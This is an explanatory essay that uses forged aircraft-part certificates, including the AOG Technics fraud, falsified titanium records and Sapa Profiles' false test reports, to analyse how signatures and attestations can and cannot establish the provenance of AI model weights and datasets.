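# Forged aircraft parts certificates and provenance assurance for model weights and datasets

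## What the papers of an aircraft part and of an AI model are meant to prove

Civil aviation keeps records of where aircraft parts come from and who has worked on them. The record of where a thing came from and what people did to it is called its provenance. For an aircraft part, the main document is the release certificate, a signed form that travels with the part. On it, an authorized person states what the part is and that it is fit to fly. Publishers of artificial intelligence (AI) models have begun to issue comparable papers: digital signatures, build records, lists of components, and descriptions of training and testing. A model here means a large set of numbers that a computer has learned from data, together with the few files needed to run it. One example is the language model behind a chatbot.

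Buyers need such papers because they cannot see the history of what they buy. A mechanic can measure the threads of an engine bolt and look for rust, but cannot see whether the steel was heat-treated correctly or whether the bolt spent five years in another engine before somebody cleaned it. A programmer who downloads a model is probably worse off. The programmer can run the model and read its answers, but nobody can tell from the billions of numbers in the file which texts the model learned from or whether a stranger altered it last week. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, starts from this problem in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), its guide to signed statements about models.

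### The release certificate

The release certificate in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Form 8130-3. The European Union uses the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Form 1, and Britain uses a separate Form 1 from its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA).

Only some people may sign a release certificate. For new parts, FAA Order 8130.21J, the agency's current instructions for the form, allows FAA inspectors to sign, along with people and organizations to whom the FAA has delegated the task, and manufacturers that hold an FAA production approval and have approved procedures for issuing the form. After a repair, the signer is someone with authority to approve the work, such as a certificated mechanic, a repair station or an airline. Under the FAA (2025) circular on maintenance records, that signer takes responsibility for the work. EASA rules also allow approved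 production organisations and approved maintenance organisations to sign. A dealer who only buys and resells bolts may not sign, and instead passes on the certificate that came with the goods or finds an authorized person to examine them and sign a new one.

The form is a sheet of numbered blocks. The table shows the blocks that matter most to a buyer, filled in for a hypothetical bag of 200 new bolts.

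| Block | What the issuer enters | Entry for the bolts |
|---|---|---|
| 3, tracking number | A unique number for this form | The maker's own number |
| 4, organization | Name and address of the issuer | The bolt factory |
| 8, part number | The number of the design | The same for every bolt of this type |
| 9, quantity | How many items the form covers | 200 |
| 10, serial number | The number of the individual item, if it has one | "N/A" |
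| 11, status | "NEW", "PROTOTYPE" or, for some exports, "USED" | "NEW" |
| 12, remarks | Anything that helps a user judge airworthiness | The batch number |
| 13a, statement | A mark in one of two boxes | Approved design, condition for safe operation |
| 13b, signature | Signature of the authorized person | A quality inspector's |
| 13c, approval number | The authority under which that person signs | The factory's FAA project number |

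For repaired parts, the signature and approval number go in block 14 instead. In 2025, ARSA, the US repair stations' trade association, and another association told the FAA that only the signature block shows whether a form for a new part is an approval by the FAA or its delegates or a release by the manufacturer, according to ARSA's *Mid-Month Member Asked* page.

The "N/A" in block 10 is ordinary. The US marking rule, in eCFR's *Marking requirements for PMA articles, TSO articles, and Critical parts* (2009), requires manufacturers to put a unique serial number on critical parts, meaning those for which the maintenance instructions set a replacement time or an inspection interval. Mechanics have to count the flights of a particular turbine disk, but not those of a washer. For an ordinary replacement part made under a parts manufacturer approval, the rule requires the maker's name or symbol,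 the part number and the letters "FAA-PMA". If the part is too small to mark, the maker may attach this information to its container. So a legitimate bolt may have no mark that distinguishes it from the others in the bag, or no mark at all.

A certificate for unserialized bolts is tied less closely to the parts themselves, because it identifies only a type of bolt, a count and perhaps a batch. Under the FAA order, anyone who owns a bulk shipment may split it, copying the form for each portion and adding the number of items, a new tracking number and their own name and address. Someone who buys twelve of the 200 bolts may therefore legitimately receive a photocopy with a dealer's note on it. The FAA forbids mixing parts that arrived with a form and parts that arrived without one, but once somebody has mixed them, there may be no way to tell the bolts apart. Small parts figure heavily in fraud.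 When the engine maker CFM traced parts that AOG Technics, a London dealer, had sold with forged papers, it found that most were non-serialized items such as bolts, nuts, washers and seals, according to Insurance Journal's *Jet Engine Maker CFM Says Suspect Parts Reached its Own Repair Shops* (2023).

Even a perfect certificate has a limited purpose. The British version must carry a warning to the installer, which the CAA words as "This certificate does not automatically constitute authority to install". The installer must still establish that the part belongs on that particular aircraft, and sign a separate entry in the maintenance records before the aircraft flies. A recent date on the form does not guarantee a recent inspection either, because an issuer who finds a clerical error may send out a corrected form, with a new date and signature, without inspecting the part again.

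### From dataset to the file a user runs

A bolt stays the same object from factory to engine. People rewrite models along the way, and often several unconnected parties do the rewriting.

Suppose a laboratory assembles a dataset of a few trillion words from web pages, books and computer code, and trains a model on it. During training, the computer predicts the next word of a passage, compares its guess with the actual word, and slightly adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, so that the next guess will be better. Training takes weeks, and machines fail, so the laboratory saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every few hours. It then uploads one checkpoint, usually a late one, to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models.

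A software company downloads the weights and trains them further on 50,000 questions and answers about tax law, producing a fine-tune. A volunteer who wants to run the fine-tune on a laptop then makes a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, though it loses some accuracy. The volunteer uploads the quantized copy to the hub, and an accountant downloads it.

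The accountant now has a file that the laboratory never saw. Any papers the laboratory issued were for its own checkpoint, and the software company and the volunteer have since changed nearly every number in it. CoSAI therefore asks for a new signature on every derived model, whether it was fine-tuned, quantized or changed in some other way. In CoSAI's terms, the software company and the volunteer are each both a consumer and a producer, so they should check the papers of what they take in and issue papers for what they send out. Because an insider at the laboratory could alter the weights between the end of training and publication, CoSAI also recommends signing the model as early as possible and again at release.

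### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Everyone who runs it on the same file gets the same result, and changing a single weight out of 8 billion produces a completely different one. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, but finding two that do would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts with the best published methods, far beyond any computer. A hash doesn't measure similarity, so saving the same weights in another format changes it as completely as sabotaging the model would. A hash on its own also doesn't show who published it, and an intruder who can replace the file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

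A digital signature ties the hash to a signer. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file, the signer's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The buyer's software then tests whether the file, the signature and the public key fit together, which they do only if someone holding the private key signed exactly that file. A forger can scan an ink signature from one certificate and paste it onto another, because a person's signature looks much the same on every form, but a digital signature moved to a different file fails the test. The buyer still has to find out whose public key it is, and has to trust that nobody has stolen the private key.

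Model signatures depend on cryptography that may be broken. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI developers, announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so their statement leaves open whether any method used to sign models is at risk. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens a signature scheme named HAWK, though it affects no system in production. Anyone who signs models that buyers will still be checking in ten years should expect to change methods and sign again.

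### Three kinds of claim

A publisher can sign a statement about a file instead of the file itself. Such a signed statement is an attestation. CoSAI divides the claims in attestations into integrity, provenance and property claims, and the tax model can illustrate each.

An integrity claim gives the hash: the software company states that the file it calls version 2 has a certain SHA-256 hash. The accountant's software can check this without help, by computing the hash again. (Real models consist of several files, so in practice the company signs a manifest, a list of the files with the hash of each.)

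A provenance claim describes how something was made. Here the company states that it produced version 2 by running a particular training program on the laboratory's published weights and its own set of 50,000 questions, and it gives the hash of each input. Nothing in the finished file directly confirms this. To check it, a buyer would have to obtain the inputs and repeat the training, or look for statistical traces of the laboratory's model in the new weights, and most buyers will do neither.

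A property claim covers anything else about the model, and CoSAI's example is a test score. The company might state that version 2 correctly answers 82 percent of the questions in a named tax examination. If the questions are public, a buyer can run the examination again. Other properties, such as the absence of private client letters from the training data, are much harder to test from outside.

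Form 8130-3 contains the same kinds of claims on one sheet. The organization and batch number concern provenance. The mark in block 13a concerns a property, that the part is in safe condition, judged against a design the regulator has already approved. A model's test score is also a claim about a property, but there is no approved design to judge the model against, only the test. Integrity is easier to check for a model than for a part. No one can compute a number from a bolt that identifies only that bolt, so a genuine certificate can end up in the wrong bag. If a model's attestation contains a hash, a buyer can compute the file's hash and see whether the attestation describes that file.

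### Forged papers and false papers

A paper is forged if the named issuer did not issue it, or if someone altered it after issue. A paper is false if the named issuer issued it but its content is untrue. A buyer needs different checks for forged and false papers.

Asking the issuer exposes a forged paper. EASA's warning to the industry, *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics*, bases every confirmed case on an attestation from the organisation named on the certificate that it had not issued the form. EASA told owners to contact the named organisation for each part. Issuers can answer because the rules make them keep copies. Some forgeries are crude enough to spot before anyone asks the issuer. Another EASA notice describes a forged Form 1 for four small parts of a jet engine, serial number "N/A", as a poor-quality scanned copy. For AI attestations, checking a digital signature amounts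 to asking the issuer automatically, and it catches both invented and altered ones. It does not catch a forgery signed with the laboratory's stolen private key, because the signature is valid even though the laboratory did not issue the paper.

A buyer cannot detect a false paper by asking the issuer, because the issuer will confirm it. The issuer need not be dishonest. EASA's *NE-08-17R3 1319M15P05*, a notice about an engine shaft, concerns a certificated repair station whose work did not meet the engine manual. Among other faults, a coating was too thick in places, and inspections may have missed cracks. If such a station certifies that the repair followed the manual, the certificate is false whether the signer lied or did not know. Likewise, if a laboratory signs weights as the untouched product of its training run after an insider has changed them, its statement is false even though its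 name and key are genuine and the hash matches.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key made the claim. To believe the claim, a buyer has to rely on their opinion of the signer or on some test of the model itself. CoSAI's guide slightly overstates what a signature proves. It advises consumers to decide first whether they trust the signer and then to check the signature, after which they "can believe the information contained in the attestation". CoSAI does acknowledge that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Its remedy for an untrue claim is that the consumer trusts the signer less from then on, but someone has to discover the untruth first, and by then the model may have been running for months.

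## How forged and false papers put parts on aircraft

In the 1990s, US prosecutors won dozens of convictions against dealers and repair shops that had sold worn, stolen or substandard aircraft parts under false papers. The danger became clear in 1989, when Partnair Flight 394, a Norwegian charter flight, crashed into the sea with 55 people aboard and investigators found counterfeit bolts in the mounting of its tail fin.

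### AOG Technics and its homemade certificates

*The Great Airplane Engine Scam* (Berberi, 2026) counts the AOG Technics affair among the biggest frauds in aviation. AOG was a broker that bought parts and resold them to airlines, repair shops and other brokers. Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, a former DJ, founded it in 2015 and ran it from his home in Surrey, near London. He had worked in aviation since 2011, for a time as a sales manager at another parts company, so he presumably knew what buyers looked for. Most of his stock was for the CFM56, the engine of many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Its maker, CFM International, is a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran.

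The fullest account is *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*, by Picken (2026), the judge who sentenced Zamora Yrala. Nobody can verify where AOG's parts came from. Picken reasons that they must have reached the company either without release certificates or with certificates that Zamora Yrala felt unable to use. Parts without a maker's certificate are harder to sell and sell for less, so a convincing forgery raised their value.

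Between January 2019 and March 2020, a logistics technician at TAP Air Portugal's maintenance division emailed Zamora Yrala copies of about 140 genuine certificates, using personal addresses at both ends. Zamora Yrala changed some details and sent customers the altered copies along with parts of unknown origin. Forgeries like these are hard to catch by eye because nearly everything on the page is authentic, presumably including the inspector's signature in many cases. Even a buyer who phoned the factory and read out the tracking number might have been told that such a form existed. To find the change, the factory would have had to compare the buyer's copy with its own.

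In April 2020 Zamora Yrala began making his own certificates. A Spanish graphic designer sent him editable PDFs of a Safran release certificate and of shipment memos, along with two fonts to install. Another man helped him from December 2020 to March 2022, and the two discussed forging documents over Skype. Zamora Yrala eventually imitated the forms used under European, American, British, Singaporean and Chinese rules, and Picken describes the results as almost indistinguishable from genuine certificates. The web history on his phone included a search about whether edits to a PDF can be hidden.

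A release certificate for a new part covers it only until it leaves the factory, so a careful buyer also wants to know how the dealer got it. Zamora Yrala forged those papers too. Investigators found 93 false memos of shipment, which purported to show that AOG had bought parts directly from Safran, and at least 41 false forms of another kind that record a part's history. Safran had never sold him any parts, according to Burke (2026), in *Surrey man jailed for selling £7m of counterfeit aircraft parts*. Each memo would have agreed with its matching certificate, but that was no evidence that either was genuine, because Zamora Yrala had made both.

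He also seems to have invented most of his colleagues. AOG's payroll listed only Zamora Yrala, his then wife, her brother and the family's nanny. But customers received emails and documents from "Michael Smith", a quality manager, "David Stevens", a quality director, and "Johnny Rico", a sales executive with the same name as the hero of *Starship Troopers*. BNN Bloomberg (2023) found that Rico's supposed photograph also appeared on a dentist's practice blog. A named quality manager suggests to buyers that somebody in the company inspects what it sells, but at AOG the quality manager was probably the man who forged the certificates.

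According to Picken's figures, AOG sold 60,234 parts with false release certificates to 50 customers between January 2019 and July 2023, for about £6.9 million. These sales made up about 90 percent of its revenue. Investigators found only 197 false certificates on Zamora Yrala's devices. One form can cover hundreds of washers, and he sometimes reused a form when he sold more of the same part. Washers have no serial numbers, so a customer could not tell that another customer had the same form. Burke's statement that Zamora Yrala forged more than 60,000 certificates seems to confuse certificates with parts.

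### How TAP and Safran found the forgery

TAP, where the first genuine certificates came from, later became AOG's biggest customer by number of parts. From April 2022 to June 2023, its maintenance division bought 34,372 parts with forged Safran or GE certificates, more than half of everything AOG sold with false certificates. AOG's parts went into 52 engines, some of which belonged to other airlines, including easyJet. Each time TAP's engine shop finished one of these engines, a TAP inspector with no reason to doubt the washers inside would have signed a genuine release for the work. The dealer's forged certificates thus led an honest, properly approved repair shop to issue releases that were false.

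Accounts differ on what first seemed wrong. Berberi writes that TAP's technicians were installing a damper, a part that reduces vibration inside the engine, when they saw clear signs of wear on it, although its papers described it as new. Bloomberg's reporters told the same story in 2023, according to Wings' *Counterfeit aircraft parts*. In February 2026, Three FM's *Ex-techno DJ jailed for selling £7m worth of fake plane parts* gave a different account, which it attributed to the Serious Fraud Office, the British agency that prosecuted the case. In that account, a bolt from AOG would not fit on an engine. The agency's press release, *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, mentions only that an airline asked Safran to check a part's authenticity.

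According to the judge, Picken, TAP and CFM had been discussing since February 2023 how a certain damper in the low-pressure turbine should be configured. Around June 21, TAP mentioned that it had also received these dampers from AOG, in new condition and with a Safran certificate. Picken mentions neither a worn damper nor a stubborn bolt. This account probably deserves the most weight, because the judge gave dates and had heard both the prosecution and the defense. A discussion about configuration is more consistent with a damper that was the wrong shape than with one that looked too old, though it may have been both.

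The accounts agree that TAP then gave Safran the details of the certificate, and that Safran replied that the person who had supposedly signed it was not an employee. Berberi says Safran answered within a few hours. The fraud had run for about four and a half years, and TAP had been a customer for 14 months, before anyone asked Safran whether the signer worked there.

TAP then confronted Zamora Yrala, who apologized by email for the "confusion". The next day "David Stevens" wrote that he and his team were starting an internal investigation and that it was "imperative" for TAP to return the parts. TAP kept them in quarantine, which preserved the best evidence of what AOG had been selling. On July 5 Safran and CFM confirmed that the certificate and the shipment memo for the dampers were forgeries. TAP sent Safran its other AOG certificates, and a week later Safran confirmed that they were forged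 too. TAP told the British regulator, the CAA, on July 13. CFM warned airlines in a bulletin at the end of the month, and on August 4 EASA and the CAA warned the whole industry, about six weeks after TAP's first question.

### What was wrong with the forms

When the supposed issuers checked the papers, they found plain mistakes. Besides the unknown signature, the purchase-order numbers were fake, according to Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Ordered To Provide Details Of Engine Parts Transactions*. Petersen (2023), in *Fake Boeing and Airbus Engine Parts Found*, adds that the reference numbers were also inconsistent. On two American forms for bushings that TAP had bought for GE's CF6 engine, the forger got the part's name wrong. The FAA (2023) warned buyers to look for the single word "Bushing" in block 7, the description. Aviation Week's *FAA Notice Adds Details To AOG Technics Parts-Sale Scheme*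 explains that GE normally uses a longer term there.

Only the issuer could have spotted most of these mistakes. An airline storekeeper has no list of Safran's inspectors and cannot see Safran's order book. The storekeeper could have caught the wrong description by comparing the form with an older, genuine one for the same bushing, but would first have needed a reason to be suspicious. Now that the FAA has published the error, a forger can correct it. Checks against an employee list and an order book will stay useful for longer, provided that buyers ask the company that holds these records.

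By September 20, 2023, CFM had identified 86 forged documents, according to Aviation Week. More than 80 were EASA Form 1s, which covered thousands of CFM56 parts. Two American forms covered hundreds of CF6 parts, and a Chinese certificate covered 32 overhauled compressor vanes. All of these appeared to come from CFM or one of its owners. The forger also used the name of Pratt & Whitney, a rival engine maker. Picken describes a sale to TAP in March 2023 of 14 overhauled parts with false Pratt & Whitney certificates. When Aviation Week's *Industry Assessing Scope, Risk Of Unapproved CFM56, CF6 Parts Documentation* appeared that September, Pratt & Whitney's parent company had said it knew of no AOG parts among its customers.

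Addison Schonland, an analyst at the consultancy AirInsight, told Berberi that the buyers had "failed to perform basic due diligence" and had put savings ahead of verification. He has a point, since an email to Safran would have exposed any of the 93 shipment memos, and CFM says that AOG was never an authorized distributor of its new parts. But a broker doesn't need a manufacturer's approval to resell parts, and a private accreditor had approved AOG. Picken argues that the buyers were entitled to assume that an approved inspector had already verified the parts. Zamora Yrala told the court that he had expected his customers to make additional checks of their own, but they were relying on the certificate.

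### Why the engine makers went to court

Safran could identify a forged certificate in hours, but it could not tell which aircraft had the parts. EASA asked owners, repair shops and dealers to search their records for anything they had obtained from AOG, "either directly or indirectly". Indirect purchases were hard to trace because an airline that had bought from a second broker, or had sent its engine to an outside repair shop, might have no paperwork with AOG's name on it. American Airlines never dealt with AOG, but it bought from suppliers that had, and it eventually found AOG's parts in 28 of its engines.

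Only AOG knew who all its customers were and where it had bought its stock. The sources mattered as much as the customers because they would help the engine makers judge the danger. A genuine Safran seal that has spent some years in another engine is a different hazard from a copy that an unknown workshop made from unknown metal.

AOG was slow to share what it knew. When the CAA asked for an urgent meeting on July 20, Zamora Yrala replied that he was on holiday and would instruct lawyers. A week later the CAA asked him to name his suppliers and confirm that he could trace the rest of his stock back to the manufacturers. He said he could, and promised to collate the information. Between August 18 and September 11, his lawyers gave the CAA details of the suppliers, certificates and customers for the questioned parts. But more suspect parts kept turning up, and the CAA sent a second list on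 September 18. The regulator could learn from such requests only about parts that somebody had already found.

CFM, GE and Safran sued on September 7 and asked the High Court in London to make AOG disclose every sale. Their lawyers argued that a company which had falsified documents on such a scale might destroy evidence, according to Claims Journal's *GE Tells Judge UK Firm Sold Thousands of Bogus Jet-Engine Parts* (2023). AOG's lawyers called the demands "onerous" and said that the CAA was already investigating, that the request went well beyond what public safety required, and that nobody had shown that all the parts had to be removed from the supply chain.

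On September 20 the judge sided with the engine makers and gave AOG 14 days to name the buyers and true sellers of its parts and hand over the invoices, certificates and shipment memos. The order covered all sales of GE and CFM engine parts since 2015, according to Quadrant Chambers' *High Court orders disclosure of sales of GE and CFM jet engine*, an account by the engine makers' barristers. By then the engine makers knew of 96 affected engines. Petersen puts the count at 126 in mid-October, and Berberi, writing in 2026, puts it at about 200, less than 1 percent of the CFM56 engines in service.

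### What the forgeries cost

Reaching even a cheap seal can mean removing an engine from the wing and taking it apart. American Airlines put its costs at $29.2 million, including $15.9 million to lease 23 replacement engines and $11.8 million for repair labor and materials. TAP lost about €6.6 million, nearly half of it because its engine shop had to turn away paying work. The known losses came to £39.3 million, more than five times what AOG had charged for all the parts with false certificates. That total is uncertain. Further losses are likely because the Serious Fraud Office had figures from only some of the companies, but Zamora Yrala's barrister suggested that some of the recorded costs might overlap.

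Zamora Yrala pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On February 23, 2026, Picken started from seven years, subtracted a third for the guilty plea, and sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. Picken also banned him from acting as a company director for eight years, and left compensation and confiscation to later proceedings. Burke reports that in Portugal, three people were in custody in a separate, ongoing investigation.

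Nobody knows whether the parts were dangerous. Zamora Yrala told the court that he had believed they were all airworthy and knew of no safety problem with any of them. On the day of his arrest, however, he had admitted in a statement that AOG "sometimes (but not always)" sold parts as the original manufacturers' products when they were not. Picken concluded that nobody could now say whether the parts had met the requirements for a certificate. EASA recommended replacing any installed part that had a falsified certificate, because it could not determine whether such parts were airworthy.

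### Titanium with a false origin

Zamora Yrala forged papers for finished parts, near the end of the supply chain. In a case that became public in June 2024, somebody falsified the papers for raw titanium before other companies made it into parts. Walker (2024), in *FAA investigating counterfeit titanium in Boeing and Airbus jets*, traces the metal from China through Turkey to the United States. In 2019 Turkish Aerospace Industries bought a batch from a Chinese supplier and resold it to several makers of aircraft parts. Their parts reached Spirit AeroSystems, an American company that builds fuselages for Boeing and wings for Airbus. Some went into Boeing 737 Max, Boeing 787 and Airbus A220 aircraft built between 2019 and 2023. These parts included doors on the 787 and, on the other two models, a heat shield near the structure that holds the engine.

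Raw titanium for aircraft comes with a certificate of conformity, which describes its quality, how the mill made it and where it came from. People familiar with the matter told Walker that an employee of the Chinese seller had apparently forged the details and listed Baoji Titanium Industry, a well-known producer, as the source. Baoji said it had not supplied the metal or dealt with the seller. The certificates were forged if they were issued in Baoji's name, and false if the seller issued them in its own. In either case, a call to Baoji would have shown that the stated source was wrong.

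The false claim would have passed from one certificate to the next as the metal changed hands. A machine shop that certifies a bracket relies on the mill's certificate for the metal. Spirit relies on the machine shop's certificate, and Boeing relies on Spirit's. All of these later certificates could be genuine and honestly signed but still wrong. They also obscure the original claim, since an airline that buys a finished aircraft does not receive records for the titanium in each bracket and would be unlikely to contact a mill in China.

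The first sign of a problem in this case was in the metal, when a parts supplier found small holes from corrosion in the titanium. Titanium International Group, an Italian company, had bought some of the titanium from Turkish Aerospace Industries in 2019. Only in December 2023 did it notice that the material looked different from its usual deliveries and that the certificates seemed inauthentic. It is unclear whether this company was the supplier that found the holes. In January 2024 Spirit told Boeing and Airbus that it could not verify the source. Boeing reported the problem to the FAA, and Italy's aviation authority notified EASA, according to Argus' *FAA, EASA probe Boeing, Airbus Ti parts* (2024).

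Spirit now had no reliable record of where the metal came from, so it turned to testing to find out whether the metal was sound. More than 1,000 tests had been done by June 2024, according to ABC News' *FAA investigating how titanium parts with falsified records wound up in Boeing*. They confirmed that the titanium was the right grade, but Spirit could not confirm that it had gone through the approved manufacturing process, and Walker reports that the material passed some tests and failed others. The process matters because two bars of the same alloy can differ in strength, and in how quickly a crack grows through them, depending on how the mill forged, heated and cooled them. A laboratory also has to destroy a piece to measure its strength, so it can only assume that the result applies to the pieces that are flying. That assumption is safe only if all the pieces came from the same mill and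 the same process, which the false certificates had put in doubt.

Boeing and Airbus said that the aircraft in service were safe. Boeing began removing affected parts from undelivered aircraft, and Spirit expected airlines to replace most of the others during routine maintenance, whatever the tests showed. ABC News asks why anyone would falsify the papers if the alloy was correct. The likely motive is money. Picken's point about engine parts probably applies to metal too, so that acceptable titanium sells for less without acceptable papers, and a forger can profit from the difference in price without supplying bad metal.

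### The A220 pylon links

Two years later, Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2026-27* (2026), issued on June 19, ordered airlines to replace parts in the pylons that hold the Airbus A220's engines to its wings. The manufacturer had learned that certain links in the pylons might be made of the wrong titanium alloy, because somebody had falsified the material's certification documents. A link made of the wrong alloy could be too weak, and could suffer damage or fail early.

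Airlines may keep flying the aircraft, but they must replace an affected link before it has made 8,500 flights or spent 17,000 hours in the air, whichever comes first. An aircraft that makes six flights a day would take almost four years to reach the first limit, so Transport Canada evidently expects the links to hold for some time. Since March 24, 2026, nobody may install another affected link on an A220. That date comes from an earlier version of the directive, Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2026-13* (2026). The June version has the same purpose and mainly corrects typing errors and removes a 90-day deadline included by mistake.

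This search is much narrower than the one for AOG's washers because the links have serial numbers. The directive lists 64 aircraft by number. Airlines must check the upper links on 11 of them, and the other 53 may have affected side links. The directive gives only three serial numbers for the side links. If nobody can determine a link's serial number, the directive treats that link as affected too, so an airline with a worn plate or a gap in its records may have to replace a good link.

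Transport Canada does not connect these links with the titanium case of 2024. It names no supplier and refers to no earlier investigation. The A220 was among the aircraft in the 2024 case, and the heat shields sat close to the engine mounts, but the technical problem appears to differ. The tests in 2024 indicated the correct alloy, while the directive is about a possibly incorrect one. Transport Canada does not state who falsified the documents, when, or how the manufacturer found out. It also does not describe the later paperwork, though whoever made the links presumably certified them on the basis of the false material documents. The earliest date in the directive is October 1, 2025, when the manufacturer issued its instructions for finding and replacing the links, more than five months before the first order.

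### Sapa Profiles, an issuer that lied about its own tests

Safran and Baoji could expose forgeries because they had not written them. In a case from spaceflight, the manufacturer itself falsified the certificates. Sapa Profiles, an aluminum company in Oregon, made extrusions, which are long pieces of metal shaped by pushing them through a die. It tested samples by pulling them until they broke, and sent customers certificates with the results. In April 2019 the US Justice Department announced that the company had falsified thousands of these certificates over 19 years, for hundreds of customers. Employees had changed failing results into passing ones, run the testing machines too fast, and cut samples in ways that broke the rules. The company and its parent agreed to pay $46 million, and a supervisor of the testing laboratory went to prison for three years.

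Some of the aluminum went into Taurus XL rockets that carried NASA satellites. The fairing, a shell at the top of the rocket that protects the satellite, has to split open and fall away during the climb. Explosive charges break its joints, so the metal in them has to fracture predictably. In 2009 the fairing stayed on, and the extra weight kept a climate satellite, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory, from reaching orbit. Investigators could not identify a single cause, and engineers changed the system that pushes the fairing apart. In 2011 the fairing on the next Taurus XL also stayed on, and NASA lost another satellite, Glory. NASA put the combined loss at more than $700 million.

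The companies that built the joints and the rocket had passed the false results along in good faith, as the buyers of the titanium apparently did. NASA's engineers spent years investigating the failures before tracing them to joints made with Sapa's aluminum, and their findings led to the criminal investigation. The scheme ran from 1996 to 2015. Asking Sapa about a certificate during those years would have exposed nothing. A customer would have needed an independent laboratory to run a tensile test on a piece of the delivered metal to detect the fraud.

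## Listing the claims to be proved and the ways each can be faked

Safran's own records were enough to expose AOG's forgeries, but exposing Sapa's false certificates required testing the metal. Anyone who issues provenance documents for a model, or decides whether to accept them, should therefore write down what must be true and who was in a position to know it before choosing a signing tool or a form.

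Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* demonstrates this step with an imaginary phone maker, PhoneCo, which signs its software updates and worries that someone will steal its private key. Each signed update carries the claims that the file has a certain hash, that no other file has the same version number, and that the software works and has no known weaknesses. The guide then identifies who can verify each claim with authority. Only PhoneCo knows whether it released a file with that hash, but anyone can look for duplicate version numbers, and a security company can examine the code.

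A claim also has to be falsifiable, according to Trillian's *Claimant Model*, which accompanies a program for running public logs. Some possible observation must be able to show that the claim is untrue. "This model answers 82 percent of the questions in a named tax examination correctly" meets this requirement, while "this model is safe" is too vague. A signature on a claim that nobody could refute is worth very little.

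The table applies this method to the tax model, from the laboratory's dataset to the volunteer's quantized copy.

| Object | What must be true | Possible witness |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The texts came from the named sources under the stated licences | The original publishers, and whoever collected the texts |
| Dataset | It contains none of the questions in the tax examination | Anyone who can search the whole dataset |
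| Checkpoint | The laboratory released this exact file | Only the laboratory |
| Checkpoint | It came from training on that dataset and nothing else | The laboratory's staff, or a program that recorded the training as it ran |
| Checkpoint | Nobody changed it between training and release | Anyone with a trustworthy hash from the end of training |
| Fine-tune | Its training started from the laboratory's checkpoint | A platform that stored the starting weights, or someone who compares the two models |
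| Fine-tune | Only the 50,000 tax questions changed it | The software company's staff, or a recording program |
| Fine-tune | It answers 82 percent of the examination correctly | Anyone with the file and the questions |
| Quantized copy | It is the fine-tune, made smaller with a named program | Anyone who can repeat the conversion |
| Quantized copy | Its files contain no hidden program | A security company |

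Witnesses are easiest to find for steps that an outsider can repeat. Sigsum's *Claimant model*, written for a system that logs signed hashes, applies this idea to software. If a publisher only signs a file, only the publisher can verify that nobody else produced it. If the publisher also releases the source code, and rebuilding it yields the same file, Sigsum lists "any interested party" as a verifier. Outsiders can check quantization this way, but usually not training, because machines round numbers slightly differently and the differences build up.

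A fine-tune falls somewhere between the two. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) points out that a platform that stores models can vouch for the starting weights, because the person making the claim cannot alter the platform's copy. But the platform may not be able to tell whether a dataset submitted later is the one that person trained on.

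A full list would be longer. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that publishers also record software versions, training settings and logs, and declare the file format, any embedded code and the permissions a model needs to run.

### Six ways papers deceive

The crudest method is to alter a copy of a genuine document, as Zamora Yrala did with the certificates that TAP's technician emailed him. In May 2026 somebody did much the same with OpenAI's model card for a model called Privacy Filter. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the security company HiddenLayer reports finding a copycat page on Hugging Face, a large model hub. The page reproduced the model card almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but it added an instruction to run a file. On Windows, that file fetched a program that stole passwords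 and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker had named the part of the code that fetched this program as though it checked the model's hash.

The same page is also an example of an invented or impersonated issuer. Its publisher was "Open-OSS", a name that a hurried reader might associate with OpenAI. AOG impersonated Safran on its forged certificates and invented a quality manager to go with them. The page's likes seem to have come mostly from fake accounts, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as an adjective and a noun followed by four digits. An invented issuer can generate a pair of keys and produce valid digital signatures, so the buyer needs to know that the key is OpenAI's.

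A genuine issuer may also lie, as Sapa did about its tensile tests for 19 years. A laboratory could sign a false statement that its training data did not include the tax examination. The model would score well partly by reproducing memorized answers.

An honest issuer can also repeat a supplier's lie. Spirit did this when it passed on parts made from titanium whose stated origin was false. The software company might state that its fine-tune was built on properly licensed text because the laboratory said so. The supplier may also have been careless rather than dishonest. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a project that documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. A publisher who copies a wrong licence from one of these datasets signs a false statement in good faith.

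An issuing process is hijacked when an outsider gains control of the issuer's private key or of the computers that prepare and sign its releases. None of the frauds at AOG, the titanium seller and Sapa involved breaking into another company's certification system. An intruder at an AI laboratory might swap a model's weights minutes before the laboratory's own software signs them. Attackers hijacked a software release in May 2026. PhoneCo defends against hijacking by publishing the hash of every genuine update in a public log and watching the log for hashes it does not recognize. This exposes a thief who signs with a stolen key, but it would not expose an intruder who changed the weights before the laboratory computed the hash, because the laboratory would recognize the hash as its own.

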